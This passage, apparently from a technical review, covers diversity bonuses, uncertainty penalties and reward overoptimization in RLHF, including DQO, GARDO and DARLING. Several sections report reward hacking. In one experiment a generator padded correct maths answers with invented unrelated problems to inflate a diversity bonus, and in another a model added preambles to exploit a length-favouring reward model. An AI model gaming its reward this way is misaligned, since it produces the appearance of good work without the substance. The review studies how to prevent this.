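The penalty helped in every case, by a margin of 15 to 26 percentage points on the two safety datasets, where InfoRM alone still allowed some hacking, and 1 to 13 points on the other two. It also beat the usual penalty for drifting from the original model's word probabilities. It won 51% to 62% of those comparisons on Helpful prompts and lost 13% to 17%, but the results were much closer on Harmless prompts.

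GPT-4 both labelled the hacked responses and judged the comparisons, so any bias it has against caution or length would affect both results. The win rates also don't measure how varied the responses were. The penalty might suppress good but unusual answers along with hacked ones, although InfoRM's compression should limit this. If the latent space omits genre, for example, a change of genre doesn't increase the distance. This omission makes the penalty more tolerant of variety, but it also makes the representation poor at rewarding variety.

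Miao and colleagues say that the pattern is specific to InfoRM. In a standard reward model, outliers "do not reliably indicate reward hacking", so they restrict the penalty to InfoRM's latent space. If so, distance in an ordinary reward model's features may not reveal hacking, and neither a bonus nor a penalty based on it would have a predictable effect on hacked responses. Their evidence about standard reward models is a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the responses, and t-SNE preserves local neighbourhoods but can distort larger distances.

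Other evidence suggests that an ordinary reward model does contain a useful signal. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, compute the elliptical quantity from a standard reward model's last layer. Here $M$ plays the role of $\Sigma$ and contains the responses in the preference data. Assuming an infinitely wide network, they prove that with high probability

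$$|r^*-\hat r|\le b\sqrt{\phi^\top M^{-1}\phi}+\text{constant}$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $\hat r$ is the predicted one and $b$ depends on the data and the required level of confidence. In an artificial set-up with a known true reward, they report that this uncertainty tracked the gap between the two rewards and signalled when training had begun to exploit the reward model.

The two findings are compatible because average uncertainty can rise as a generator starts to exploit its reward model, even if the measure cannot identify which individual responses are hacked. The papers also measure distance from different sets of responses, which affects what the elliptical quantity means.

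| Responses used to build the matrix | What a high value indicates | How the method uses it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model's preference data | The predicted reward is uncertain | Penalty (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Responses from the starting model | The generator has moved away from its starting point | Penalty (Miao and colleagues) |
| Current responses to the same prompt | The response differs from its group | Bonus (Tuyls and colleagues; *Rubric Curriculum RL*) |

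Only the first row directly measures uncertainty about a learned reward. A response can differ from the others in its group and still resemble many responses in the preference data, so a developer could reward differences within the group while penalising distance from the preference data.

The form of the penalty also determines how much variety it allows. Zhang and colleagues train against the worst scoring weights in a plausible range, but they use one set of weights for all responses together. Their penalty therefore depends on $g$, the difference between the average vector of the generator's responses and that of a set of reference responses:

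$$b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}$$

Suppose $M=\text{diag}(100,1)$ and $b=1$. If all of a generator's responses lie one unit from the reference average along the second axis, the penalty is 1. If half of them instead lie one unit in the opposite direction, $g$ and the penalty are both zero. A penalty on each response's distance from the reference average would be 1 in both cases. Pessimism based on $g$ therefore discourages the generator from moving as a whole in an uncertain direction, but allows it to spread out on both sides of the reference responses.

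### Optimism, pessimism and new labels

An elliptical bonus is optimistic about uncertain rewards, while the penalties are pessimistic. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how closely related the two are. If the reward for an output has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the reward to use in training is

$$\tilde r=\mu\pm\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

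where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The plus sign comes from averaging over the uncertainty in a Bayesian model of the problem. The minus sign comes from assuming that an adversary chooses the reward, at a cost for departing from the expected distribution.

The sign can change which output training favours. Suppose $\beta=0.5$, a familiar output has a predicted reward of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an unfamiliar one has a predicted reward of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The pessimistic rewards are 1.99 and 0.5, so training favours the familiar output. The optimistic rewards are 2.01 and 2.5, so it favours the unfamiliar one.

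Optimism makes sense if someone will rate the unfamiliar output. Suppose its true reward is −1, and a rater reports this value with a noise variance of 1. The rating and the earlier prediction carry equal weight, so the new estimate is 0.25 with a variance of 0.5. This one rating lowers the optimistic reward from 2.5 to 0.75, and training returns to the familiar output. If no rating follows, the optimistic reward stays at 2.5 and every training step pushes the generator further towards a bad output.

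*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) studies this kind of repeated labelling. In each round, developers train a reward model on the available comparisons and train the generator against it. Annotators then compare new pairs of the generator's responses, and developers add those comparisons to the data for the next round. Without an exploration bonus, annotators may never see a good response that the generator rarely produces.

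Li, Oh and Li also prove that some earlier exploration bonuses do not encourage exploration. With the usual drift penalty, one common form leaves the optimal generator unchanged. With several other penalties, it favours responses that the original model already produces often. Their own bonus raises the probability of responses that are rare under the original model. Rarity is a rough substitute for uncertainty about the reward, since an unusual phrasing of a familiar answer can be rare even if its reward is easy to predict. They chose this bonus partly because they think elliptical methods require too much computation for large language models, although Zhang and colleagues' version needs little, since it uses a matrix that they invert once, before training.

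An automatic checker provides the same protection as new human labels, because it evaluates every response as the generator produces it. This may be why the bonus helped on mathematics problems in the study by Tuyls and colleagues but gave mixed results with the fixed judge in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two studies also differ in their tasks, models and bonus weights. None of these papers tests the same elliptical bonus both with a fixed reward model and with one that receives new labels.

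Pessimism is not always better with a fixed reward, either. In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with eight judges for each problem. Each judge gave a reward of 1 to an answer that matched its own, but only six, three or one of the eight had the right answer. Training on the best-of-set objective was more robust to the wrong judges than training on the average reward or on either of two pessimistic combinations of the judges' rewards.

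However, the pessimistic rules were badly suited to this test. One used the lowest of the eight rewards, which is 0 for every answer if any two judges disagree. The other subtracted the standard deviation from the mean. If three of the eight judges are right, the correct answer has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48, so it scores below an answer that every judge rejects. The experiment shows that spreading outputs across a few plausible rewards can work without new labels. But the generator could not search for unfamiliar outputs that a learned reward model overrates, which is the main risk of an elliptical bonus.

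Both optimism and pessimism require a realistic estimate of uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues point out that a standard reward model outputs only a score, and that its training data often record narrow and overwhelming preferences in the same way. Errors in the estimate can have large effects. With $\beta=0.1$, doubling the estimated standard deviation from 1 to 2 increases the change in the reward from 5 points to 20.

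The elliptical estimate also covers only uncertainty about the scoring weights and takes the features as given. Zhang and colleagues derive a bound in which any part of the true reward that the features can't express goes into a constant, and they drop that constant when comparing responses. If a fabricated citation leaves $\phi$ unchanged, the response gets the same estimate as an honest one, so an elliptical bonus does not favour it and a penalty does not discourage it. New labels can make the reward model score the two differently only if training also changes the features.

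## Measuring diversity with a separate encoder

Developers can measure quality with the reward model, whose features are $\phi_r$, and diversity with a separate encoder, whose features are $\phi_d$. The errors in the two measurements then no longer have to coincide. The table gives four invented examples of how two stories written for the same prompt can differ.

| Difference | Changes $\phi_r$ | Changes $\phi_d$ | Bonus computed from $\phi_r$ | Bonus computed from $\phi_d$ |
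|---|---|---|---|---|
| One is a ghost story, the other a comedy | No | Yes | None | Credit |
| One opens with an apology | Yes | No | Credit | None |
| The characters have different names | No | Yes | None | Credit |
| One contains an invented quotation | No | No | None | None |

Using a separate encoder corrects the errors over genre and the apology. But it introduces a new error by counting a change of names as variety, which most readers would not do, and it does not address the invented quotation.

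Using a separate encoder makes exploitation harder because a useless change is rewarded only if it increases the distance in $\phi_d$ without lowering the score from $\phi_r$. Suppose the reward model fails to penalise 10% of the useless changes a generator might make, and 10% increase the distance in the encoder. If these errors are independent, 1% of the changes are rewarded, but if both errors occur on the same changes, 10% are.

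Using a separate encoder also means that the reward gap between two outputs no longer necessarily adds to the distance between them. Quality can still affect the distance indirectly, because garbled text may lie far from fluent text in any encoder's space.

Sharing features saves only a little computation, though that saving is the main practical argument for it. Chen and colleagues timed training with and without a separate sentence encoder. With the encoder, each step took 22.5 seconds instead of 21.0 on a story-writing task, and the times differed by less than 2% on the other three tasks.

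### DQO step by step

The method of Chen and colleagues, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is called Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO). Each training step works as follows:

1. The generator writes $k$ responses to a prompt, usually four.
2. A Skywork reward model with 1 billion parameters scores each response. Dividing the scores by the highest value seen in practice puts them on a scale similar to the bonus.
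3. MiniLM, a small general-purpose sentence encoder, turns each response into a vector of length 1, and the dot products of these vectors fill the similarity matrix $K$.
4. Each response receives its quality score plus $\alpha$ times its own share of the group's log-determinant diversity.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the generator.

The share in step 4 is needed because the log-determinant belongs to the whole group. If every response received the full amount, a duplicate would earn as much as the one response that differed from the rest. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the diversity that the group would have without response $i$:

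$$b_i=\log\frac{\det(K+I)}{\det(K_{-i}+I)}$$

where $K_{-i}$ is the similarity matrix of the other responses. The subtracted term does not depend on response $i$, so it reduces the noise in the training signal without changing its average.

For example, suppose three of four responses are identical and the fourth is orthogonal to them. The determinant for the group is 8. It falls to 4 without the unusual response and to 6 without one of the duplicates. The unusual response's score is therefore $\log 2\approx0.69$, and each duplicate's score is $\log(8/6)\approx0.29$. If all four were identical, each score would be 0.22.

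This leave-one-out bonus is the logarithm of one plus the response's elliptical bonus, computed with $\lambda=1$ against the other responses in the group. DQO therefore uses almost the same calculation as Tuyls and colleagues, but on sentence embeddings instead of the generator's hidden states. With four responses, the bonus lies between 0.22 and 0.69. At $\alpha=1$, a response can thus gain at most 0.47 by being different, nearly half of the highest scaled quality score.

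In the geometric interpretation described earlier, reward sets a vector's length and meaning sets its direction. When $\alpha$ equals the strength of the drift penalty, and without the added identity matrix, each response's vector is

$$\psi(x,y)=\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}}\;\phi_d(y)$$

Multiplying one vector's length by $a$ multiplies the squared volume by $a^2$, so at $\alpha=1$ one extra point of reward multiplies the squared volume by $e\approx2.7$. Rotating two responses from a cosine of 0.9 to a right angle multiplies the squared volume by 5.3, the same as adding 1.66 points of reward. In DQO, length and direction come from different networks, but if the reward model supplied both, a change in quality would usually change the vector's direction as well as its length.

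With the identity matrix that Chen and colleagues add for stability, the same rotation is worth only 0.23 points. In a test on general instructions, they reduced the weight on this matrix from 1 to 0.1, which makes diversity count for more. The share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.69 to 0.96, but the average reward fell from 6.56 to 3.44. At a weight of 0.5, both variety and reward were slightly higher than at 1.

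### Results for DQO

Chen and colleagues first trained models to recommend a city to visit and sampled 100 recommendations from each. The baseline algorithm, GRPO, compares each response's reward with the average for its group.

| Training | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Reward only (GRPO) | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| With mean pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
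| With log-determinant (DQO) | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven other cities once each |

Mean pairwise distance led to two dominant cities, as expected, since two distant clusters are enough to make it high. The log-determinant produced 11 cities instead of four, although seven of them appeared only once. By these counts, two randomly drawn recommendations would name different cities 6% of the time with reward only, 62% with pairwise distance and 71% with DQO. Most of the improvement therefore came from having a diversity bonus at all.

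The larger experiments used language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives results for Dolly (general instructions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), with ten responses per prompt. One competing method gives extra reward to unlikely correct answers, and another encourages randomness in the choice of each token.

| Method | Dolly: distinct four-word sequences | Dolly: best reward in 10 | GSM8K: distinct four-word sequences | GSM8K: solved in 10 attempts |
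|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.64 | 8.39 | 0.32 | 87.9% |
| Bonus for unlikely answers | 0.70 | 8.50 | 0.86 | 80.4% |
| Token-level randomness | 0.75 | 7.70 | 0.38 | 92.6% |
| DQO | 0.69 | 8.74 | 0.42 | 91.2% |

DQO is the only method that improved on reward-only training in all four columns. On GSM8K it solved slightly fewer problems on the first attempt, 76.3% compared with 76.8%, but more within ten attempts, where useful variety should help.

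The evidence on quality is weaker for Dolly because the scores come from the same Skywork model that supplied the training reward, so exploiting that model would look like an improvement. A single response scored 5.92 on average for DQO and 5.65 for reward-only training. Elsewhere in the paper, the same DQO configuration averages 6.56, a discrepancy larger than its reported advantage over reward-only training.

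The best diversity weight $\alpha$ also differed between the tasks. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 on Dolly reduced the average score from 5.92 to 5.42. On GSM8K, even $\alpha=5$ did not hurt performance, and the model solved 77.7% of problems on the first attempt and 93.3% within ten.

A small human study suggests that people can see the gain in diversity. For each of 18 prompts, participants saw four responses from DQO and four from the baseline, in random order, and rated which set was more diverse on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score in favour of DQO was 0.66 overall, above 0.5 for 17 prompts and exactly 0.5 for the other.

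The study also compared participants' diversity scores with those from GPT-4o-mini, which Chen and colleagues used as an automatic judge. They describe the two sets of scores as highly correlated, but the correlation between the published scores is about 0.41. Both sets mostly rated DQO's outputs as more diverse, but they matched much less on which prompts showed a large difference.

### What the encoder ablation tests

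Chen and colleagues repeated the training with other encoders in place of MiniLM, trying three on each of four tasks. The table shows the quality results for two of the tasks.

| Encoder | Dolly: average reward | Dolly: best reward in 10 | GSM8K: solved on first attempt | GSM8K: solved in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 5.92 | 8.74 | 76.3% | 91.2% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 5.75 | 8.57 | 76.5% | 90.9% |
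| gte-small | 5.89 | 8.50 | not tested | not tested |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | not tested | not tested | 77.4% | 90.4% |

The diversity scores were similarly close, and the same was true for news summaries and short stories. DQO therefore doesn't seem to depend on the particular sentence encoder.

The ablation compares five general-purpose text encoders but does not include the Skywork reward model. The results show that one separate encoder can replace another, but not whether a separate encoder is better than a shared representation. Testing that would require two training runs with the same quality scores, one using distances from MiniLM and the other using distances from the reward model's last layer, and people to compare the variety of the outputs. The encoders may also agree partly because they share weaknesses.

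### Irrelevant text after a correct answer

In an earlier version of the GSM8K experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the reward model with a check of the final answer. The generator learned to solve the problem and then add unrelated material. After correctly calculating that someone had 110 coins, one response continued with a multiple-choice question about the last digits of powers of five. The check ignored everything after the answer, but the encoder embedded the whole response, so the extra text increased the diversity bonus without reducing the reward for correctness.

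Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and the response. The generator then padded its answers with text that superficially resembled the prompt. When asked how many hours Bobby spent on lunches and breaks, it answered correctly and then invented a problem about walking Bobby's dog. The added text kept the similarity to the prompt high while differing enough from the other responses to raise the diversity term.

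They did not see this behaviour when a reward model scored the whole response, so they used reward models for the main experiments. The quality score and the encoder were separate in both cases, but only the reward model's score covered the added text. Separate measurements can correct each other only if both cover the part of the response that the generator is manipulating.

A reward model can score every response and still not penalise padding. *Forty Shades of Blue*, which also combines a Skywork reward model with MiniLM, reports that its version of GLM-4-9B began adding preambles such as "As a model...". The paper attributes the preambles to a reward model that gives long answers higher scores. Removing them raised the score on NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the original model's 4.14.

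### GARDO: a separate encoder for images

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply the same separation to image generators. They measure diversity with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. For a group of 24 images with unit embeddings $e_i$, each image's diversity is its cosine distance to the nearest other image:

$$d_i=\min_{j\neq i}(1-e_i^\top e_j)$$

They use this distance to adjust the image's advantage $A_i$, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

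$$A_i'=\begin{cases}A_i\,d_i & \text{if } A_i>0\\ A_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If two images both have an advantage of 1 and their nearest neighbours are 0.3 and 0.1 away, their adjusted advantages are 0.3 and 0.1. A poor image with an advantage of −1 stays at −1, however unusual it is. Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward, the advantage has a natural zero at the group's average, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the adjusted advantages.

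The rule has two weaknesses. An image can be above average in a bad group and still be poor, and an excellent image with an exact duplicate has an adjusted advantage of zero. He et al. report mean distances of around 0.2, so the formula shrinks almost every positive advantage and shrinks those of near-duplicates most. They nonetheless describe the adjustment as amplifying diverse images.

*GARDO* also defends against reward hacking in a way that does not involve diversity. It compares how highly the training reward and two other reward models rank each image. It then penalizes drift from a reference model on the roughly 10% of images that the training reward overrates most, and updates the reference model as the generator improves.

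The table shows results for GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. HPSv3 is a preference model that was not used in training. Diversity is the mean cosine distance multiplied by 100.

| Generator | GenEval score (training reward) | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO without a drift penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
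| GRPO with a light drift penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| *GARDO* without the diversity adjustment | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| *GARDO* | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of the diversity adjustment. It raised measured diversity by a quarter without reducing the training reward, and the HPSv3 score also improved. When the training reward was the accuracy of text rendered in the image, the adjustment raised diversity from 19.9 to 21.6.

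He and colleagues computed these diversity scores with DINOv3, the encoder they had used in training, so some of the gain could come from changes that appear only in DINOv3's representation. The improvement in HPSv3 makes it less likely that the generator increased diversity by producing visibly worse images, but it is not evidence about diversity. When they applied *GARDO* to a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, diversity was 14.6, higher than for the other versions trained with that algorithm but well below the original model's 21.8.

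The quality scores in the main experiments came from object detection and text recognition, which check for specific properties of the image. The results therefore support the general idea of measuring diversity separately, but they give little evidence about how errors in a learned preference model combine with errors in an encoder. In a further experiment on the image generator Flux.1-dev, with the preference model HPSv2 as the reward, *GARDO* also did better than the baseline on rewards it had not trained on, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of DINOv3.

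### Forty Shades of Blue: a separate encoder with a threshold

*Forty Shades of Blue* also uses the distance to the nearest alternative. Suppose six responses form two clusters of three identical texts, and the two clusters' embeddings are at right angles. Each response has a mean cosine distance of 0.6 from the others, but its distance to the nearest one is 0. The nearest-neighbour rule therefore gives no credit for the pattern that made mean pairwise distance misleading in the city experiment.

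The model gives each of the six responses in a different numbered role, assigned by an instruction as simple as "You are role 3". During training, it learns to answer differently in each role. Without a role instruction, the model answers as usual, so a person who wants one reliable answer does not have to accept a deliberately unusual one.

The three methods combine their separate measurements in different ways.

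| | Chen and colleagues | He and colleagues | *Forty Shades of Blue* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score | Skywork reward model | Mainly object detection or text recognition | Skywork reward model |
| Diversity encoder | MiniLM | DINOv3 | MiniLM |
| Credit for diversity | Contribution to the log-determinant | Distance to the nearest image | Distance to the nearest response |
| Combination | Weighted sum | Multiplies above-average advantages | Added above a quality threshold |
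| Effect on a poor but unusual output | It can earn the bonus | None if it is below average | None if it is below the threshold |

With a diversity weight of 100 and role prompts, the model in *Forty Shades of Blue* answered 5.4% of questions correctly on seven general benchmarks without the threshold, compared with 71.6% with it. The separate reward model's score still counted toward the total reward without the threshold, but the diversity term was so much larger that it overwhelmed that score.

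In the paper's title example, the trained model named 40 shades of blue in 100 responses, while the original Qwen3-8B named 18. This result is useful because anyone can count the shades without an encoder. The table shows broader results on Infinite-Chat, a set of open-ended prompts. The discriminator is a classifier that estimates whether two responses are meaningfully different. It uses embeddings from all-mpnet-base-v2 and was trained on labels from a model that tests whether one text implies another.

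| Model | Mean cosine distance | Discriminator score |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.132 | 0.400 |
| Trained with the threshold | 0.482 | 0.472 |
| Trained for diversity only | 0.993 | 0.656 |

The raw gains are 265% for distance and 18% for the discriminator, but the two measures have different ranges. As a share of the gap between the original and the diversity-only model, the gains are 41% and 28%, so the discriminator confirms an increase but suggests a smaller one.

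Neither measure detects useless variety. The diversity-only model scores highest on both, although it answered only 10.7% of the general benchmark questions correctly when prompted with roles.

The quality of the varied answers is less certain than the gains in diversity. Infinite-Chat has no quality score, so *Forty Shades of Blue* instead uses accuracy on the general benchmarks with the roles switched off, which doesn't measure the quality of the open-ended responses. The other tasks do score the varied answers. Without step-by-step reasoning, the NoveltyBench score rose from 4.58 to 5.47, while on a test of proposing follow-up research papers, diversity rose only slightly and quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96.

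With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the mean distance on Infinite-Chat reached 0.909 and the Vendi score reached 9.04 out of 10. Answers to the same question normally share a topic, so values this high suggest that some responses drifted off topic. The NoveltyBench score in this setting fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

### Independence and relevance

When a separate encoder gives a diversity bonus for a difference that makes a response worse, the reward model can offset the bonus with a lower reward. It doesn't offset the bonus for a trivial difference, such as new names in a story, because the story's quality is unchanged. Suppose new names earn a bonus of 0.2 and leave the reward unchanged, while a new plot earns a bonus of 0.3 but lowers the reward by 0.2 because the generator is less practised at it. The net gain is 0.2 for the names and 0.1 for the plot, so training favours new names, even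 though the encoder gives the plot a larger bonus and the reward model scores both stories correctly.

DQO's short stories may show this effect. GPT-4o-mini rated their diversity at 0.8, compared with 0.4 for the baseline, and listed the variety of names and professions as a strength. It also described their structure as fairly consistent, with retired people looking back on their lives. On Dolly, the judge counted varied formatting as well as varied content in DQO's favor.

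Examples in *Forty Shades of Blue* raise a similar question about how useful added variety is. When asked for one cocktail made with rum, the original model named a piña colada three times and a margarita three times, although a margarita normally contains tequila. The trained model gave six different rum drinks, including a mojito, a "Midnight Mallard" with an optional glowing feather, and a drink from a fictional world's library. Someone writing a fantasy novel would probably find more of this variety useful than someone planning a party.

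The reward model's features are more selective, since training adapts them to what annotators preferred. They are more likely to leave out differences in names and feathers, but also changes of genre. A general encoder retains more of the differences that a particular reader might value, along with many that no reader would. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the quality of the embeddings, and suggest a diversity measure that adapts to each task.

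In *DSDR*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2026) score the diversity of mathematical solutions using both text and formulas, because two solutions can read alike but use different algebra, or the reverse. Each response's score is the average of two parts: its mean distance from the other responses in a frozen text encoder's space, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the share of its formulas that appear in no other response. For example, a solution with a scaled mean distance of 0.2 and one unique formula out of four scores 0.225. Only correct solutions receive the diversity bonus, which is capped.

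A more reliable quality signal can also limit irrelevant differences, at least those that make the output worse. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to play characters. They reward each response for its distance from the centre of its group in a sentence encoder's space. To measure quality, they use a language model to compare pairs of responses in both orders, and they discard a pair if the two verdicts conflict. The table compares this pairwise version with one that scores each response separately.

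| Training | Consistency with the character's style | General response quality | Clusters of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.04 | 3.11 | 3.28 |
| Pairwise judgments, no diversity bonus | 4.97 | 2.81 | 1.84 |
| Pairwise judgments and diversity bonus | 4.99 | 2.60 | 2.27 |
| Separate scores and diversity bonus | 4.22 | 2.72 | 7.67 |

With separate scores, the responses formed more than twice as many clusters as the original model's, but were only slightly more consistent with the character. Cao and colleagues conclude that the diversity bonus came to dominate training. The encoder and the bonus were the same in both versions, so the better result with pairwise judgments came from the quality signal. Even in the pairwise version, the bonus reduced general response quality from 2.81 to 2.60.

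As in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, rescaling the bonus within each group may have made small differences matter more. If the spread exceeds a minimum, the response furthest from the centre gets a bonus of 1 and the closest gets 0.

Measures built for a particular task can also count irrelevant differences. If the formula comparison in *DSDR* matched expressions literally, rewriting $x+y=10$ as $y+x=10$ would count as a new formula, although both solutions would use the same algebra.

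## Human judgments of difference

A general sentence encoder counts new character names as variety because it was not trained on which differences matter to readers. Developers can instead ask people whether outputs differ and train a diversity measure on the answers.

These answers contain information that preference comparisons lack. Comparisons between equally liked stories split evenly whether or not the stories differ in genre. But if readers see two ghost stories with similar plots and a comedy, and are asked whether the second ghost story or the comedy is more like the first ghost story, most will choose the second ghost story.

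The two questions also train an encoder differently. With a linear head, a preference comparison directly pushes feature vectors only along the scoring weights $w$. If a reader instead says that output 1 is more like output 2 than like output 3, training can reduce $\|z_1-z_2\|^2-\|z_1-z_3\|^2$, where $z_i$ is the vector for output $i$. The gradient with respect to $z_1$ is $2(z_3-z_2)$, so a training step moves $z_1$ in the direction from $z_3$ to $z_2$. That can be any direction, so genre can shape the vectors even if it has no effect on quality.

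People can also find one set of images more diverse but prefer another. In the image study by Ding and colleagues, one prompt was for an astronaut riding a horse on Mars. Most participants found the search results more diverse than the top-scoring ordinary samples, but more than half preferred the ordinary samples.

### Learning a distance from comparisons

Ding and colleagues proposed learning diversity from such judgments in October 2023, eight days after the first version of a similar proposal by Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*. Ding and colleagues show an evaluator one reference output and two others, and ask which of the two is more like the reference. If the answer is output 2, the loss is

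$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\; m+D(z_1,z_2)-D(z_1,z_3)\big)$$

where $D$ is a distance and $m$ is a margin. With a margin of 0.5 and distances of 0.4 and 0.6, the loss is 0.3. It reaches zero once output 3 is at least 0.5 further from the reference than output 2.

Wang and colleagues instead ask which two of three outputs are most alike and which two differ most. With only two outputs, people would have to put a number on their similarity, and larger sets would take longer to judge. The method then applies the Bradley-Terry model with similarity $s$ in place of reward:

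$$P\big(\text{1 and 2 are more alike than 1 and 3}\big)=\sigma\big(\lambda\,[s(x_1,x_2)-s(x_1,x_3)]\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly a gap in similarity affects the prediction.

Despite their titles, both papers computed most of their judgments instead of asking people. They could do this because they used simulated robots for which the true diversity measure was known. Ding and colleagues tested a robot arm, where diversity meant reaching different positions, and a robot in a maze, where it meant ending in different places. The table gives the total quality of the best solutions found across all positions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

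| Source of the diversity measure | Robot arm | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the data, without judgments (best version) | 53.0 | 40.0 |
| Judgments collected before the search | 54.5 | 35.6 |
| Judgments collected in four rounds during the search | 72.5 | 42.0 |
| True measure | 74.8 | 42.7 |

Both versions with judgments used the same number of them, so the improvement came from asking about newer solutions. The scores cover every solution the search found. When only the solutions it kept are counted, the version with judgments collected during the search scored 56.4 on the arm and 22.5 on the maze, well below the 74.8 and 42.7 reached with the true measure. The learned measure guided the search well, but it also led the search to discard many different solutions as duplicates.

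The arm needed 1,000 judgments and the maze only 200, but both tasks were unusually easy to learn because the true measure was already a linear projection of the features. The arm's features were sines and cosines whose weighted sum gives the position of its tip, and the maze's features included the robot's position at every step.

Wang and colleagues trained a whole network on recordings of four walking robots, grouped into 25,000 sets of three. The true measure was how much of the time each foot touched the ground. Their main version ranked all three pairs in a set correctly 31% to 72% of the time, depending on the robot, compared with 17% for guessing. They list the number of judgments required as a limitation.

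Accuracy on held-out judgments is a useful but imperfect guide to how well a measure will work in a search. When Ding and colleagues increased the number of judgments for the arm, accuracy and search results both improved. Wang and colleagues compared six learned measures on each of four robots. In their published averages, the rank correlation between accuracy and search score is 0.89, 0.71 and 0.60 for three robots, but 0.09 for the fourth. On that robot, the most accurate measure (56%) led to a much lower search score than one with 35% accuracy.

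The image search described earlier used DreamSim in place of human judgments of difference. DreamSim was trained on about 20,000 human-labelled sets of three images, and it may have introduced its own errors. For one prompt about a city, the search found both day and night scenes but little other visible variety. Ding and colleagues think DreamSim probably generalises poorly to different cityscapes.

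### NoveltyBench and functional equivalence

Later work on text uses a simpler judgment of whether two responses are the same or different. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two responses as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as the same.

The definition also depends on quality. Someone who has read a good answer gains little from a garbled one, so under a strict reading of the definition the two are equivalent. In a reward model's features, by contrast, a difference in quality tends to move responses farther apart.

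The paper's authors labelled 1,100 pairs of responses, and its contributions note lists one of them as responsible. They used 1,000 pairs to train a classifier based on the language model DeBERTa and kept 100 for testing. The classifier's accuracy is 79% in the main text but 71% in an appendix. With only 100 test pairs, even the higher figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The classifier still matched the labels better than BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlapping wording, or BERTScore, which compares word embeddings.

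To count distinct answers, the benchmark compares each new response with one random member of every existing group. The response joins the first group that the classifier considers equivalent, or starts a new one if none match. Each comparison is another chance to merge different answers by mistake. If ten answers are all different and the classifier wrongly merges 10% of pairs, independently of one another, the expected count is about 7.

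### DARLING

Li and colleagues' method, DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), multiplies each response's quality score by its diversity. It measures diversity with an equivalence classifier like NoveltyBench's. In each group of eight responses, a response's diversity is the share of the other seven that the classifier labels as different from it.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real users. They also tested a simpler diversity measure, the share of a response's four-word sequences that appear in none of the other responses. The quality columns show win rates judged by GPT-4o, and the last column shows the average number of distinct answers per NoveltyBench prompt.

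| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| Quality only | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality only, without rescaling | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × unique word sequences | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

The third row is needed for a fair comparison. Standard training divides the reward differences within a group by their standard deviation, which magnifies noise when the rewards are close together. DARLING and the version with word sequences both omit this rescaling. Quality-only training without it achieves 3.8 points of DARLING's 6.4-point gain on AlpacaEval and 7.0 points of its 7.7-point gain in creative writing.

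The increase in distinct answers depends much more on the classifier than on rescaling, since quality-only training without rescaling produced only 2.28 distinct answers. The two changes work best together, but even with rescaling, the classifier raised the count only to 3.35.

For this model, DARLING mostly prevented a loss of diversity, as 5.49 is barely above the original 5.28. The 70-billion-parameter model gained more, rising from 2.95 distinct answers to 4.26 with DARLING, while quality-only training reduced the number to 2.31. Its AlpacaEval win rate was also higher, at 80.4% compared with 73.3%.

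For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained another classifier to recognise whether two solutions use different strategies. A checker gave each solution a quality score of 1 or 0. The table gives Qwen3-4B-Base's averages over four sets of competition problems.

| Training | Solved on first attempt | Solved within 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| Quality only | 23.4% | 53.4% |
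| Quality × unique word sequences | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |

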